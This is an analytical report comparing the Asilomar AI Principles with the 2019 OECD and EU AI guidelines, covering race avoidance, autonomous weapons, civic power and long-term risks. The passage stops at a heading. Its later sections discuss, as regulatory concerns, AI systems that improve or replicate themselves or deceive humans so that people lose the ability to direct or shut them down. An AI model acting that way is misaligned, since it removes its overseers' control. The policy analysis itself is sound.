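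The OECD proposed small changes to both clauses. Clause 1.1 would explicitly mention environmental sustainability. Clause 2.4 would mention better public services and the use of social protection to support people whom AI displaces. Social protection usually includes cash payments such as unemployment benefit, so this proposal goes further towards sharing money than the 2019 wording. It would still apply only to people who had lost work, so the insurer's other 40 clerks would have no claim to any of the €1.3 million.

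## Research cooperation, race avoidance, weapons and civic processes

The two 2019 texts differ most over lethal autonomous weapons. The EU guidelines warn against them, and the OECD principles don't mention them. Neither text includes Asilomar Principle 5, that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The other principles in this group mostly survive in altered form, often with governments taking over a duty that Asilomar gave to researchers.

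| Asilomar principle | OECD Recommendation (2019) | EU guidelines (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research goal | Recast | Carried over |
| 2. Research funding | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| 3. Science-policy link | Carried over | Recast |
| 4. Research culture | Recast | Narrowed |
| 5. Race avoidance | Dropped | Dropped |
| 17. Non-subversion | Narrowed | Recast |
| 18. AI arms race | Dropped | Carried over |

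Because the AI4People paper left out Principles 1 to 5, anything in the EU guidelines that resembles them probably came from somewhere else.

### The goal and funding of research (Principles 1 and 2)

Under Principle 1, AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Undirected research here means making systems more capable without regard to what the capability is for. In its draft guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence similarly valued AI for improving the lives of individuals and society, not for its own sake, and it kept this idea in the final version. The group applied the idea to the development and use of AI as well as to research, so the principle counts as carried over.

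In clause 2.1, the OECD says governments should consider investing in research "to spur innovation in trustworthy AI", but it does not specify what researchers should aim for. The Asilomar research goal survives indirectly, because beneficial outcomes are part of the OECD's first principle for trustworthy AI. The clause helps ministers decide which projects to fund but gives scientists little guidance on what to work on.

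In Principle 2, the Future of Life Institute wanted investments in AI to be accompanied by funding for research on its beneficial use, including "thorny questions in computer science, economics, law, ethics, and social studies". One example was how to make systems robust enough to do what people want without malfunctioning or getting hacked. Clause 2.1 of the OECD Recommendation covers almost the same subjects: "challenging technical issues" and the social, legal and ethical implications of AI. It also mentions long-term investment, interdisciplinary work, and open datasets that are representative and respect privacy.

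The OECD's version is weaker because governments need only "consider" public investment, and because it doesn't tie investment in AI to research on making AI beneficial. Suppose a government spends €500 million on AI for ports and factories, then doubles that budget a year later. Under Asilomar Principle 2, some research on making AI beneficial should accompany the new money. Under OECD clause 2.1, the government could leave its ethics programme at €5 million and say that it had considered more. Principle 2 doesn't set a proportion either, so a government determined to limit this research funding could get around both.

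The EU guidelines contain even less about funding. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence listed technical subjects that needed more research, including repeatable results, robustness to bias and corruption, and models of cause and effect. It planned to cover these in its separate report on policy and investment. The final guidelines advise organisations to foster research, share the results with the public and train experts in AI ethics, but do not specify who should pay.

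### Cooperation among researchers and with governments (Principles 3 and 4)

Principle 3 calls for "constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers". Officials and technical experts had such an exchange in AIGO, where they scoped the OECD principles together. The OECD also made the exchange permanent. Its Recommendation instructs the digital economy committee to provide a forum on AI policy and to foster "multi-stakeholder and interdisciplinary dialogue". Clause 2.5 encourages international initiatives to build long-term expertise. The principle clearly survived, although researchers have to share these forums with companies, unions and campaigners.

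Under the heading "Stakeholder and social dialogue", the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence suggested panels on which technical, legal and ethical experts would meet representatives of customers and employees. The panels would include people whom Principle 3 leaves out but give no particular role to policy-makers, so the principle counts as recast.

Asilomar Principle 4 calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers. In clause 2.2, the OECD instead asks governments to support digital infrastructure and "mechanisms for sharing AI knowledge, as appropriate". Its example is a data trust, in which a trustee manages data for the people or organisations that supply it. Five hospitals might pool their scans in one, and a start-up could then train a system on more data than it could collect alone. This would not require rival developers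 to trust each other or disclose failed experiments. The OECD therefore kept the principle of cooperation mainly in the form of access to resources, with special attention to small and medium-sized firms.

The closest EU wording is in footnote 38 of the final guidelines, which makes all relevant actors responsible for creating common safety and security norms across borders and for building mutual trust. This is close to Principle 4 and partly overlaps with Principle 5. However, the footnote belongs to a passage on protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, and a company could easily work through the seven requirements without reading it, so Principle 4 counts as narrowed.

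The expert group added footnote 38 after its December 2018 draft, probably in response to the consultation. In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Avin and Belfield proposed measures from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report they had co-written about how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might use AI. The footnote cites the same report. They proposed learning from the cybersecurity community and sharing some sensitive research only within a trusted group. They also suggested red teaming and whistle-blower protection, both of which are in the final guidelines.

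This is good circumstantial evidence, but other people who commented on the draft may also have recommended the report. The group also did not take all of Avin and Belfield's advice, since it merged robustness and safety, which they thought worked best as "stand-alone requirements". The report's many authors included Roman Yampolskiy, who signed the Asilomar principles, and Jack Clark, who attended the conference. So people involved with Asilomar may have influenced footnote 38 even if nobody writing it had Principle 4 in mind.

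### Race avoidance (Principle 5)

Under Principle 5, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The worry is that each team might prefer to test its system for longer but release it early for fear that a rival will release first. If the teams could rely on each other to finish their tests, none would lose by waiting.

Neither of the 2019 texts repeats the Asilomar principle that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The OECD instead hoped to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", meaning something companies compete on, like price. Under clause 2.3, governments should encourage "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI" and support an "agile transition" from research to deployment. The clause also suggests testing systems in controlled environments before companies scale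 them up. Such testing could catch dangerous faults, but it doesn't require agreement between rival companies.

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had a similar hope, which it called "responsible competitiveness". In its draft, the group wrote that ethics could inspire "a unique brand of AI", and that Europe could spread its ethical approach only "when competitive at global level". Europe was therefore competing in the AI race while also advising others on how to conduct it.

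The best argument that Principle 5 was not dropped is that the OECD and EU texts both mention shared standards. In clause 2.5, the OECD wants governments to promote "consensus-driven global technical standards", and footnote 38 of the EU guidelines refers to common safety norms. If every maker of surgical robots has to pass the same test, none of them gains by skipping it. But clause 2.5 makes governments responsible for promoting standards, and neither passage mentions the pressure to release a system early. A generous reader could still say the EU text narrowed the principle rather than dropped it.

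### Does competing on trust prevent corner-cutting?

Defenders of the 2019 texts could reply that cooperation is unnecessary if the market rewards safety. Car buyers can look up crash-test results, and no manufacturer wants the worst score. If customers choose AI systems the same way, a company that cuts corners will lose business, and competition will achieve the aim of Principle 5 without requiring rivals to trust each other.

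Whether this works depends on what customers can see. Suppose a company that makes software for reading X-rays could earn an extra €40 million by skipping the final tests and launching six months early. Skipping them carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost €300 million in lost sales, or €15 million on average. The company therefore gains €25 million on average by skipping the tests, even though its customers would punish it severely if they found out.

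If hospitals could check which products had passed the tests, and skipping the tests immediately cost the company €60 million in orders, the company would do better to wait. The reply is therefore sound for products that outsiders can test before anyone buys them. It is also stronger for the EU guidelines than for the OECD Recommendation, because the EU expert group provided for audits, whereas the OECD made nobody responsible for showing that a system had passed a test.

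A member of the EU expert group had a more basic objection to marketing AI as trustworthy. In a commentary reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. This is partly a dispute about words, since people do speak of trusting a bridge. But it matters here because the company decides whether to cut corners, and customers can test its product more easily than they can find out whether its managers overruled the engineers.

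The market also does little for people who aren't customers. A firm that buys software to trade electricity cares whether the software makes money, but the households that would lose power if it caused blackouts have no say in the purchase. The market deals even less well with very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. To a company worth €1 billion, a small chance of causing €50 billion of damage looks much like the same chance of going bankrupt. Liability law has the same limit unless the company has to carry enough insurance.

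Finally, competing on safety can discourage the cooperation that the Asilomar Principles call for. Under Principle 5, a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a training method its rivals also use should warn them. If safety is a selling point, however, the developer has a reason to fix its own system quietly and let the others fail. It might warn them anyway, since one company's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation, but the OECD's approach gives it no clear duty to do so.

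The market argument is strongest for ordinary products with visible faults, which probably included most AI sold in 2019. A race would be most dangerous for systems whose failures would be rare, enormous and mostly harmful to third parties, and the argument is weakest for those systems.

### Autonomous weapons (Principle 18)

Principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Such weapons can select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The EU expert group carried the principle into its final guidelines, where it included autonomous weapons among its examples of critical concerns. It had removed the idea of "red lines" from that section. The group warned that developing these weapons could lead to an "uncontrollable arms race" on an unprecedented scale, and it supported the European Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018.

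In the draft of this passage, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence also stated that people must remain responsible for all casualties, and noted that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage, for example by sparing children. The final version omits both statements.

The expert group went further than Asilomar by supporting the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Parliament adopted the resolution by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. It called for an EU common position ensuring meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions and, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*, for international negotiations on a legally binding prohibition. Asilomar's Principle 18 calls only for avoiding an arms race. Two rival states could satisfy it by agreeing to keep no more than 100 autonomous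 drones each, while a ban would prohibit all of them.

The expert group took much of its wording from the Parliament. *European Parliament speaks out against “killer robots”*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Parliament described the weapons as ranging from missiles that can select their targets to learning machines with the "cognitive skills" to decide whom to fight, when and where. The expert group described them the same way. The Asilomar principle is therefore not the immediate source of the passage.

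Asilomar's organisers may still have influenced the EU warning on autonomous weapons through their other campaigns. CHAI's *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), a news item from an AI safety centre at Berkeley, quotes a part of the resolution that cites two open letters and a pledge. The Future of Life Institute published the first letter in July 2015, a year and a half before it held the Asilomar conference, and more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it. In August 2017, 116 company founders signed the second. In the pledge, 240 organisations and 3,089 individuals promised never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons. The EU warning would probably have existed without Principle 18, but it may have depended on this wider campaign.

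The OECD Recommendation doesn't mention weapons. An obvious explanation is that defence isn't the OECD's business. The OECD describes itself as a forum where governments address "the economic, social and environmental challenges of globalisation". Weapons also had another forum, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) called the convention the appropriate framework and added that policy on weapons should not hamper civilian AI research. Governments that agreed had good reason to keep weapons out of an economic text.

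The OECD's economic remit can't fully explain why its principles omit weapons. The OECD included human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which are not narrowly economic, and its definition of an AI system doesn't exclude military ones. The EU expert group had an equally civilian task, advising the Commission on ethics and investment, but it wrote about weapons anyway. The EU experts needed only to agree among themselves, while the OECD text had to be acceptable to governments with large armed forces. No published record shows that anyone proposed a weapons clause to the OECD, so it is impossible to tell whether governments would have blocked one.

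Governments have continued to disagree at the UN. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), 128 states agreed in November 2026 to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, which fell well short of the binding ban that many wanted. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) lists the United States and Russia among the reluctant states.

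### Civic processes and the power of those who control AI (Principle 17)

Under Principle 17, the power that people gain by controlling highly advanced AI should "respect and improve, rather than subvert" the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends. Even a system that does exactly what its owner wants could make the owner powerful enough to ignore voters, courts or parliaments.

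Principle 17 counts as narrowed in the OECD principles, which keep its limit on people. Under clause 1.2, AI actors should respect the rule of law and democratic values, and the preamble recognises that AI has implications for democracy. But the clause's list of values mostly protects individuals and groups, through values such as privacy, equality and labour rights. It doesn't mention elections or public debate, and it includes no call to improve them.

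The EU expert group wrote much more about civic processes. Under the final guidelines, AI systems should maintain and foster democratic processes, and must not undermine human deliberation or voting systems. "Foster" is quite close to Asilomar's "improve". Under requirement 1.6, organisations should also assess a system's effects on institutions, democracy and society at large, and take particular care with political decisions and elections. The principle counts as recast because these duties apply to individual systems rather than to the power gained by controlling the best ones.

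Suppose a company with a far more capable AI system than anyone else's faces a referendum on whether to break it up. It uses the system to write a different letter to each of 20 million voters, choosing the true facts most likely to persuade that person. Its opponents can afford only a few leaflets. Under the OECD text, a critic could complain that the company had failed to respect democratic values, but would struggle to identify which value. Under the EU guidelines, the company should at least have assessed the effect on the vote, and a critic could argue that it had undermined deliberation. Principle 17 fits best, because the problem is how much power the company has over a decision about itself, but none of the three texts provides a way to stop the company.

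In the EU draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence came closer to this concern by warning that "people with the power to control AI" might be able to manipulate others on an unprecedented scale. The group later cut this sentence but kept a more general request for attention to imbalances of power, such as those between employers and employees. The draft's proposed remedy was to make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, but the company could label all 20 million letters as AI-written and still win the referendum.

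## The five longer-term principles in the EU guidelines

The EU expert group kept a paragraph on longer-term concerns in its final guidelines, but cut the parts closest to Asilomar Principles 19 to 23. In its December 2018 draft, the group warned about self-improving AI and recommended investing resources in understanding long-term risks. The final April 2019 text contains neither. It mentions superintelligence once, in a footnote stating that many people consider such ideas unrealistic.

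| Asilomar principle | EU draft (December 2018) | EU guidelines (April 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 19. Capability caution | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| 20. Importance | Narrowed | Narrowed, almost to nothing |
| 21. Risks | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | Narrowed | Dropped |
| 23. Common good | Dropped | Dropped |

### The passage in the draft

Section 5 of the draft covered five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, citizen scoring, autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns" (section 5.5). The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence said at the top of section 5 that its members disagreed about the section. It put a second notice above section 5.5, calling that passage "highly controversial" and asking the public for comments.

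The group assumed that all current AI was "still domain-specific" and needed skilled people to specify its targets precisely. It considered long-term concerns speculative by nature and thought the risks might be very unlikely but very harmful. It therefore recommended keeping these concerns in view and investing in "minimizing epistemic indeterminacy", which means learning more about risks that nobody can yet estimate.

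It gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

- *Artificial consciousness* is AI with subjective experience. The group wrote that it could create large amounts of suffering, and that some systems might need rights. It noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build it.
- *Artificial moral agents* are systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them. The group thought they would make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands.
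- *"Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving" artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a general system that can develop a more powerful successor. The group feared that human values might not survive this process, even if the designers had built them in carefully.

Only the third example also appears in the Asilomar list. The draft was milder than Principle 22, which requires strict controls. It said only that research in this area should adhere to safety conditions and an ethics of risk, and it left out systems that copy themselves. But it did give a reason, which Principle 22 does not. If each generation of a system has a 95% chance of passing its values on intact, the chance that the original values remain after ten generations is only about 60%.

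The other two examples suggest that the passage owed more to one member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, than to Asilomar. Metzinger is a philosopher at the University of Mainz who has long worked on consciousness. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, attribute the warnings to him and others. The unusual term "epistemic indeterminacy" also reappears in his later article on machine consciousness, Metzinger (2025), *Applied ethics*. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped pay for the Asilomar conference, was also in the group and may have argued for the example about self-improvement, but no public account describes his part in the discussion.

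### The final wording

The full text on the European Commission's website still has a paragraph headed "Potential longer-term concerns". The table compares it with section 5.5 of the draft.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI | "Still domain-specific" | "Still domain-specific" |
| Likelihood and harm | Probability perhaps very low, harm perhaps very high | Uncertain, with a high impact |
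| Examples in the main text | Artificial consciousness, moral agents, self-improving AGI | None |
| Examples in footnotes | The same three, each with an explanation | AGI, artificial consciousness, moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI, without explanation |
| The unforeseen | "Unknown unknowns" and "black swans" | "Unknown unknowns" and "black swans" |
| Recommended action | Consider the risks and invest in understanding them | Consider the risks and make "regular assessments" |
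| Disagreement | Members had not agreed | Many people consider the examples unrealistic |

A black swan is an event that has a very large impact but is so rare that nobody may have observed one before. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

The heading of the section on long-term risks survived in the guidelines, along with a short paragraph of main text that includes a recommendation. Klöver and Fanta wrongly reported that the section had "disappeared completely", leaving only a hint in a footnote. The footnote they quoted, number 76, belongs to the surviving paragraph. Metzinger made a similar overstatement when he wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", in a commentary reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

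Their complaint is still mostly fair. The final main text mentions certain long-term concerns without describing them. The expert group also moved the critical concerns from its first chapter, on ethical purpose, to a closing section of examples, so an engineer looking for instructions could stop reading before reaching them.

The new paragraph is in one respect less dismissive than the old one. The draft described the risks as speculative, perhaps very improbable, and apparently part of "the very distant future". The final main text drops these phrases and calls the developments uncertain. Footnote 76 now expresses the doubt, but about all five examples at once, so someone who expects AGI within twenty years but thinks conscious machines are a fantasy would not know whether to agree with it.

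### Red lines

Metzinger has described the drafting in several places, and his account includes two disputes that are easy to confuse. One was about "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever the benefits, and the other was about the longer-term passage.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining the red lines. According to Klöver and Fanta, they held several workshops and proposed limits on research into autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports Metzinger's account that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger says industry representatives gave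 an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

A second member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports part of this account. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. EUobserver quotes her describing the group as "very diverse".

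Business had enough seats to block a consensus. In slides for a presentation at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Only four of them were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta counted lobbying associations as business too, which brought its share to 26 of 52. EUobserver also counted 26 business representatives, but out of 56 members, perhaps because it included people who joined later. It found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies.

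But industry lost at least one argument. EUobserver reports that Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the text, and that other members refused. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, said people were angry about Google's practice but did not object to its wording.

Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", which his slides define as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021, so the charge was wrong as a prediction that there would be none, but it could still be right about delay. Pachl had been preparing the group's recommendations on regulation, and Klöver and Fanta report that work on them stopped in November 2018 so that the guidelines would be ready in time. A shortage of time, rather than a plan to obstruct regulation, could explain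 the pause.

Metzinger thought better of the guidelines than the phrase "ethics washing" suggests. He told the Parliament that they were an excellent first step and much better than anything in China or the United States. He also proposed spending 12.5% of the money for AI investment on a European ethics centre and a teaching network across universities.

None of this shows that companies cut the longer-term passage. The four red lines that Klöver and Fanta list are about uses of AI that already existed or were in development. The draft published in December 2018 already called the red lines "critical concerns" but still contained the whole passage on self-improving AI. The reported opposition to that passage came from academics.

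### Dignum and Floridi

Klöver and Fanta write that two members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the longer-term concerns remained in the document. Theirs is the only report of these threats. They don't give a date, quote either person or include a reply, and their main informant on the drafting was Metzinger, who had lost the argument. Their account also doesn't fully match what happened, since the concerns remained in reduced form and Floridi was still describing himself as a member in May 2019. If the report is accurate, the shorter paragraph was probably a compromise.

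Neither Dignum nor Floridi seems to have published an explanation. They can't have objected to every mention of the subject, because both had co-written the AI4People paper, which cited recursive self-improvement as a threat. But in a 2016 essay for Aeon, Floridi had argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, and that worrying about them distracted people from more pressing problems. Someone who believed this would naturally not want his name on a policy document that listed artificial consciousness among its critical concerns.

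There were also practical reasons for cutting the passage. The group was writing for organisations that build and use AI now, and a hospital manager checking a triage system can do something about biased data but nothing about the moral status of future machines. By placing self-improvement next to consciousness, the drafters also made the more technical worry easier to dismiss along with the more philosophical one.

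Floridi, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, defended the guidelines a month after they appeared and cited Metzinger among the critics. In reply to the charge that the guidelines were weak because nobody could enforce them, he argued that law sets the rules of the game but doesn't show people how to play well. He accepted that the guidelines were not very original. More than 70 sets of principles already existed, and he feared that organisations would choose whichever best justified what they were doing. He thought an authoritative standard would make this harder.

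Floridi did not mention the longer-term paragraph, but parts of his argument would support a stronger version of it. He wrote that people should not settle how much to delegate to AI "through trial and error", and called "innovate first, fix later" a potentially costly mistake. If that is true of a chatbot, it is more obviously true of a system that nobody could switch off. Floridi could consistently reply that planning is worthwhile only for things that might really happen, so the disagreement is about how plausible such systems are.

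Floridi's critics have pointed to his funding. His laboratory at Oxford had money from Google and Microsoft, and in 2019 he joined a Google advisory council that the company cancelled after a week. He told EUobserver that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom". The funding explains little here, because he had published his doubts about intelligent machines before the expert group existed, and Google had no obvious reason to fear a paragraph about machine consciousness.

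### The sceptical argument in 2025

AlgorithmWatch published the English translation of Klöver and Fanta's article. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) develops the sceptical case further, with three objections.

One objection is that people begin by assigning some probability to AGI and end by treating its arrival as a fixed constraint on every other policy, forgetting that societies could choose to promote or avoid it. This is a good objection to some writing about AGI, but it doesn't count much against section 5.5, because the expert group called the scenarios speculative and proposed research to find out more. Asilomar Principle 22 also treats self-improvement as something people can control.

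AlgorithmWatch also objects to false precision. Suppose an official multiplies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe by eight billion lives and gets 8,000 expected deaths. If the chance is really one in ten thousand, the answer is 800,000. Nobody knows which probability is right, so the calculation looks rigorous but mostly repeats the initial guess. The drafters avoided this by giving no numbers, and they stated in their footnote on black swans that nobody can compute the probability of such events scientifically.

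The remaining objection, from AlgorithmWatch, is that concentrating on humanity's survival draws attention to imagined catastrophes, even though it can seem neutral because hardly anyone is against survival. This objection has some force against a government that spends its whole AI safety budget on superintelligence while welfare offices use faulty software, but less against one paragraph in a forty-page document whose seven requirements were nearly all about present-day systems.

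### Responses to the consultation

The group had asked the public specifically about section 5.5, but Avin and Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who were among the most obvious candidates to defend it, did not do so. Their submission covered robustness, safety and malicious use over roughly the next five years. They suggested mathematical proofs that a system will operate as intended, forecasting of dangerous capabilities, and monitoring of the hardware, talent and data used in AI, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. They also advised against the "robot apocalypse" trope, which they said had obvious shortcomings.

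Their reasons may have been tactical, since near-term proposals were more likely to succeed. Some of the measures would also help with self-improving systems. For example, a regulator that monitored large purchases of AI chips would be more likely to notice a project to automate AI research. But the submission did not explicitly support the members who wanted to keep the passage.

In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) recalls that he commented on the draft in January and later worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, but that the group used none of it. He shares Metzinger's disappointment and quotes his verdict that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed".

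The Center for Data Innovation (2019), by contrast, criticized the draft as a whole, saying that its negative tone could put European students off careers in AI and that the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". The draft received more than 500 comments, so the responses cited here can't show which way most of the public leaned.

The consultation closed on 1 February 2019. Metzinger's slides show meetings on 14 and 25 February and 18 and 19 March, with delivery to the Commission on 20 March. The group had less than seven weeks to read the comments, revise every chapter and reach a consensus. That left little time to settle a deep disagreement, so anyone prepared to leave over a single paragraph had considerable bargaining power.

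### Safety measures that depend on capability

While shortening the longer-term passage, the expert group strengthened requirement 1.2, on technical robustness and safety. The final version makes the level of safety measures depend on the size of the risk, which in turn depends on the system's capabilities. Under the guidelines, where people can foresee that "the development process or the system itself" will pose particularly high risks, they should develop and test safety measures proactively.

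The draft's requirement on safety contained neither sentence. The nearest equivalent was in the requirement on human oversight, where the group wrote that more autonomous systems need more extensive testing and stricter governance. For very advanced AI, capability is a better measure than autonomy of how much testing and governance a system needs. A system that only answers questions has little autonomy, but it could still be dangerous if it produced a workable design for a new virus.

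The new sentences preserve much of Principle 21, which calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of AI's risks. Both texts require more effort for greater risks, and both require some of that effort in advance. The guidelines lack Asilomar's emphasis on "catastrophic or existential" risks. A company could conscientiously apply requirement 1.2 to a warehouse robot without ever considering whether any of its products might threaten society as a whole.

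Principle 22 is harder to judge. If a laboratory planned to let an AI system redesign its own training and produce successive versions for two weeks, without human review between them, Requirement 1.2 would apply before the laboratory released anything, because it covers the development process. Since each version would be more capable than the last, the safety measures should also become stricter with each one. On this reading, the requirement serves much of Principle 22's purpose.

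The difficulty is that people must be able to foresee the risk. If the managers think self-improving AI is unrealistic, they won't foresee a high risk, and nothing in the guidelines will alert them to it. The draft's description of how such a system could lose its designers' values might have done so. Principle 22 requires strict controls on any system designed to improve itself rapidly, whether or not the managers foresee a risk.

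Requirement 1.2 also had more official weight than anything the group wrote about black swans, because the Commission endorsed only the seven requirements.

### Verdicts on the five principles

**Capability caution (19)** counts as narrowed. It begins "There being no consensus", and the EU group had no consensus either. The group recommended preparing for unknown unknowns, but it also reported, without comment, that many people consider AGI and superintelligence unrealistic, which is the kind of assumption Principle 19 warns against.

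**Importance (20)** barely survives. The expert group's draft included a call for resources, like the one in Principle 20. The final text keeps only the idea that high impact justifies regular attention, and the term "transformative AI" in a footnote.

**Risks (21)** survived more fully than the other four, mainly because of requirement 1.2. It counts as narrowed because the guidelines don't require planning for catastrophic or existential risks in particular. Regular assessment is also not the same as mitigation, though it might lead to it.

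**Recursive self-improvement (22)** is dropped. The final text mentions neither self-improvement nor self-replication. Requirement 1.2 could cover systems that do either, as it could any dangerous system, but Principle 22 was meant to single them out.

**Common good (23)** is dropped for a similar reason. The guidelines mention superintelligence, which the draft's longer-term passage did not, but they don't restrict who may develop it or for whom. Under requirement 1.6, all AI systems should ideally benefit all human beings, but this general aim doesn't rule out a superintelligence that serves one state or one company.

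### The premise about domain-specific AI

Both versions of the passage rest on the statement that AI is still domain-specific. This was reasonable in December 2018, when engineers usually trained a separate system for each task, but it began to look weaker before the group had finished. On 14 February 2019, when the group held one of its meetings on the revised draft, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could summarise, translate and answer questions, though often badly, without specific training for any of these tasks.

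The premise that AI systems are narrow no longer holds in 2026. A single general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract, interpret a chart and prove new mathematical theorems. Users set its goals in ordinary language, often vaguely, so it is also no longer true that skilled engineers must specify every target precisely. EU law dropped the premise in 2024, when the AI Act defined a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality".

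Developers also use their models for some of the research and programming behind the next models. People still choose the projects and decide what to release, so this is not the "unsupervised" process described in the draft. But how close it is to recursive self-improvement now depends on how much supervision remains, and nobody can still reasonably place recursive self-improvement in the very distant future.

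The draft's first example was consciousness, and a system's generality doesn't settle whether it is conscious. Metzinger complained in 2025 that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" had dismissed the topic when the guidelines appeared, and said it was now everywhere. He still found no widely accepted theory that could determine whether a system is conscious. He cited an argument that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is well above 0.1%, and that a risk of this size is too large to neglect. But he thought the most immediate danger was that many people will wrongly believe their chatbots are conscious. The renewed interest shows that the topic deserved more than a footnote, but it doesn't show that the sceptics of 2019 were wrong about machine consciousness.

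### The regular assessments

The guidelines don't specify who should carry out or fund the "regular assessments", or how often they should take place. There is no sign that anyone carried them out under that name. The only follow-up work listed on the Commission's page about the guidelines is the trial and revision of the assessment list, which concerned the seven requirements. The expert group finished its work in the summer of 2020.

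Even a modest review, with a few experts meeting every two years, would have been useful. They would have had to reconsider the premise about domain-specific AI in 2021, after GPT-3, and again in 2023, after ChatGPT. Because nobody was assigned to review the guidelines, the premise stayed in them unchanged while legislators dealt with the consequences elsewhere.

### What returned in EU law

Recital 110 of the AI Act discusses the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and risks from models that copy themselves ("self-replicating") or train other models. Training another model is a step towards recursive self-improvement. Self-replication was in Principle 22, but the EU expert group had left it out of even its draft.

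A recital helps to interpret a law but doesn't create duties. The duties are in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 explains these duties in more detail. It names loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always consider, and defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists self-improvement, self-replication, deception, and AI that creates or improves other AI on its own among the possible causes. The Code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act.

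These provisions are much closer to Principles 21 and 22 than anything in the 2019 guidelines is, and they apply to identifiable companies. They contain no equivalent of Principle 23.

Their origin can only partly be traced. The recital cites "international approaches", and its phrase about self-replication closely matches one in a code of conduct that the G7 governments issued in October 2023. According to *Risto Uuk*, a staff biography on the Future of Life Institute's website, the institute's head of European policy contributed to the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. An employer's biography is weak evidence of how much he changed the law, but it does show that the organisation behind the Asilomar list worked on this part of it.

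The Act may still not cover the laboratory with the two-week experiment. Its duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, and it exempts much research and testing before that point. A company that kept a self-improving system for its own use could argue that the Act didn't apply, whereas Principle 22 covers such a system whether or not anyone sells it.

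## The five longer-term principles in the OECD Recommendation

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation has no clause on very advanced AI and doesn't mention catastrophic or existential risk, self-improvement, self-replication, superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some of its general wording loosely resembles Asilomar Principles 19 to 21, but the drafters could easily have written it without the Asilomar list. In 2024 the OECD added a sentence on overriding and shutting down systems, which covers part of Principle 22, but Principle 23 still has no equivalent.

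| Asilomar principle | Nearest wording in the OECD Recommendation (2019) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 19. Capability caution | Future applications "may be hard to foresee" (preamble) | Narrowed, almost to nothing |
| 20. Importance | AI is "transforming societies" (preamble), and governments should prepare for this (2.4) | Narrowed |
| 21. Risks | Continuous risk management (1.4) | Narrowed |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | None | Dropped |
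| 23. Common good | None on superintelligence | Dropped |

### The nearest matches

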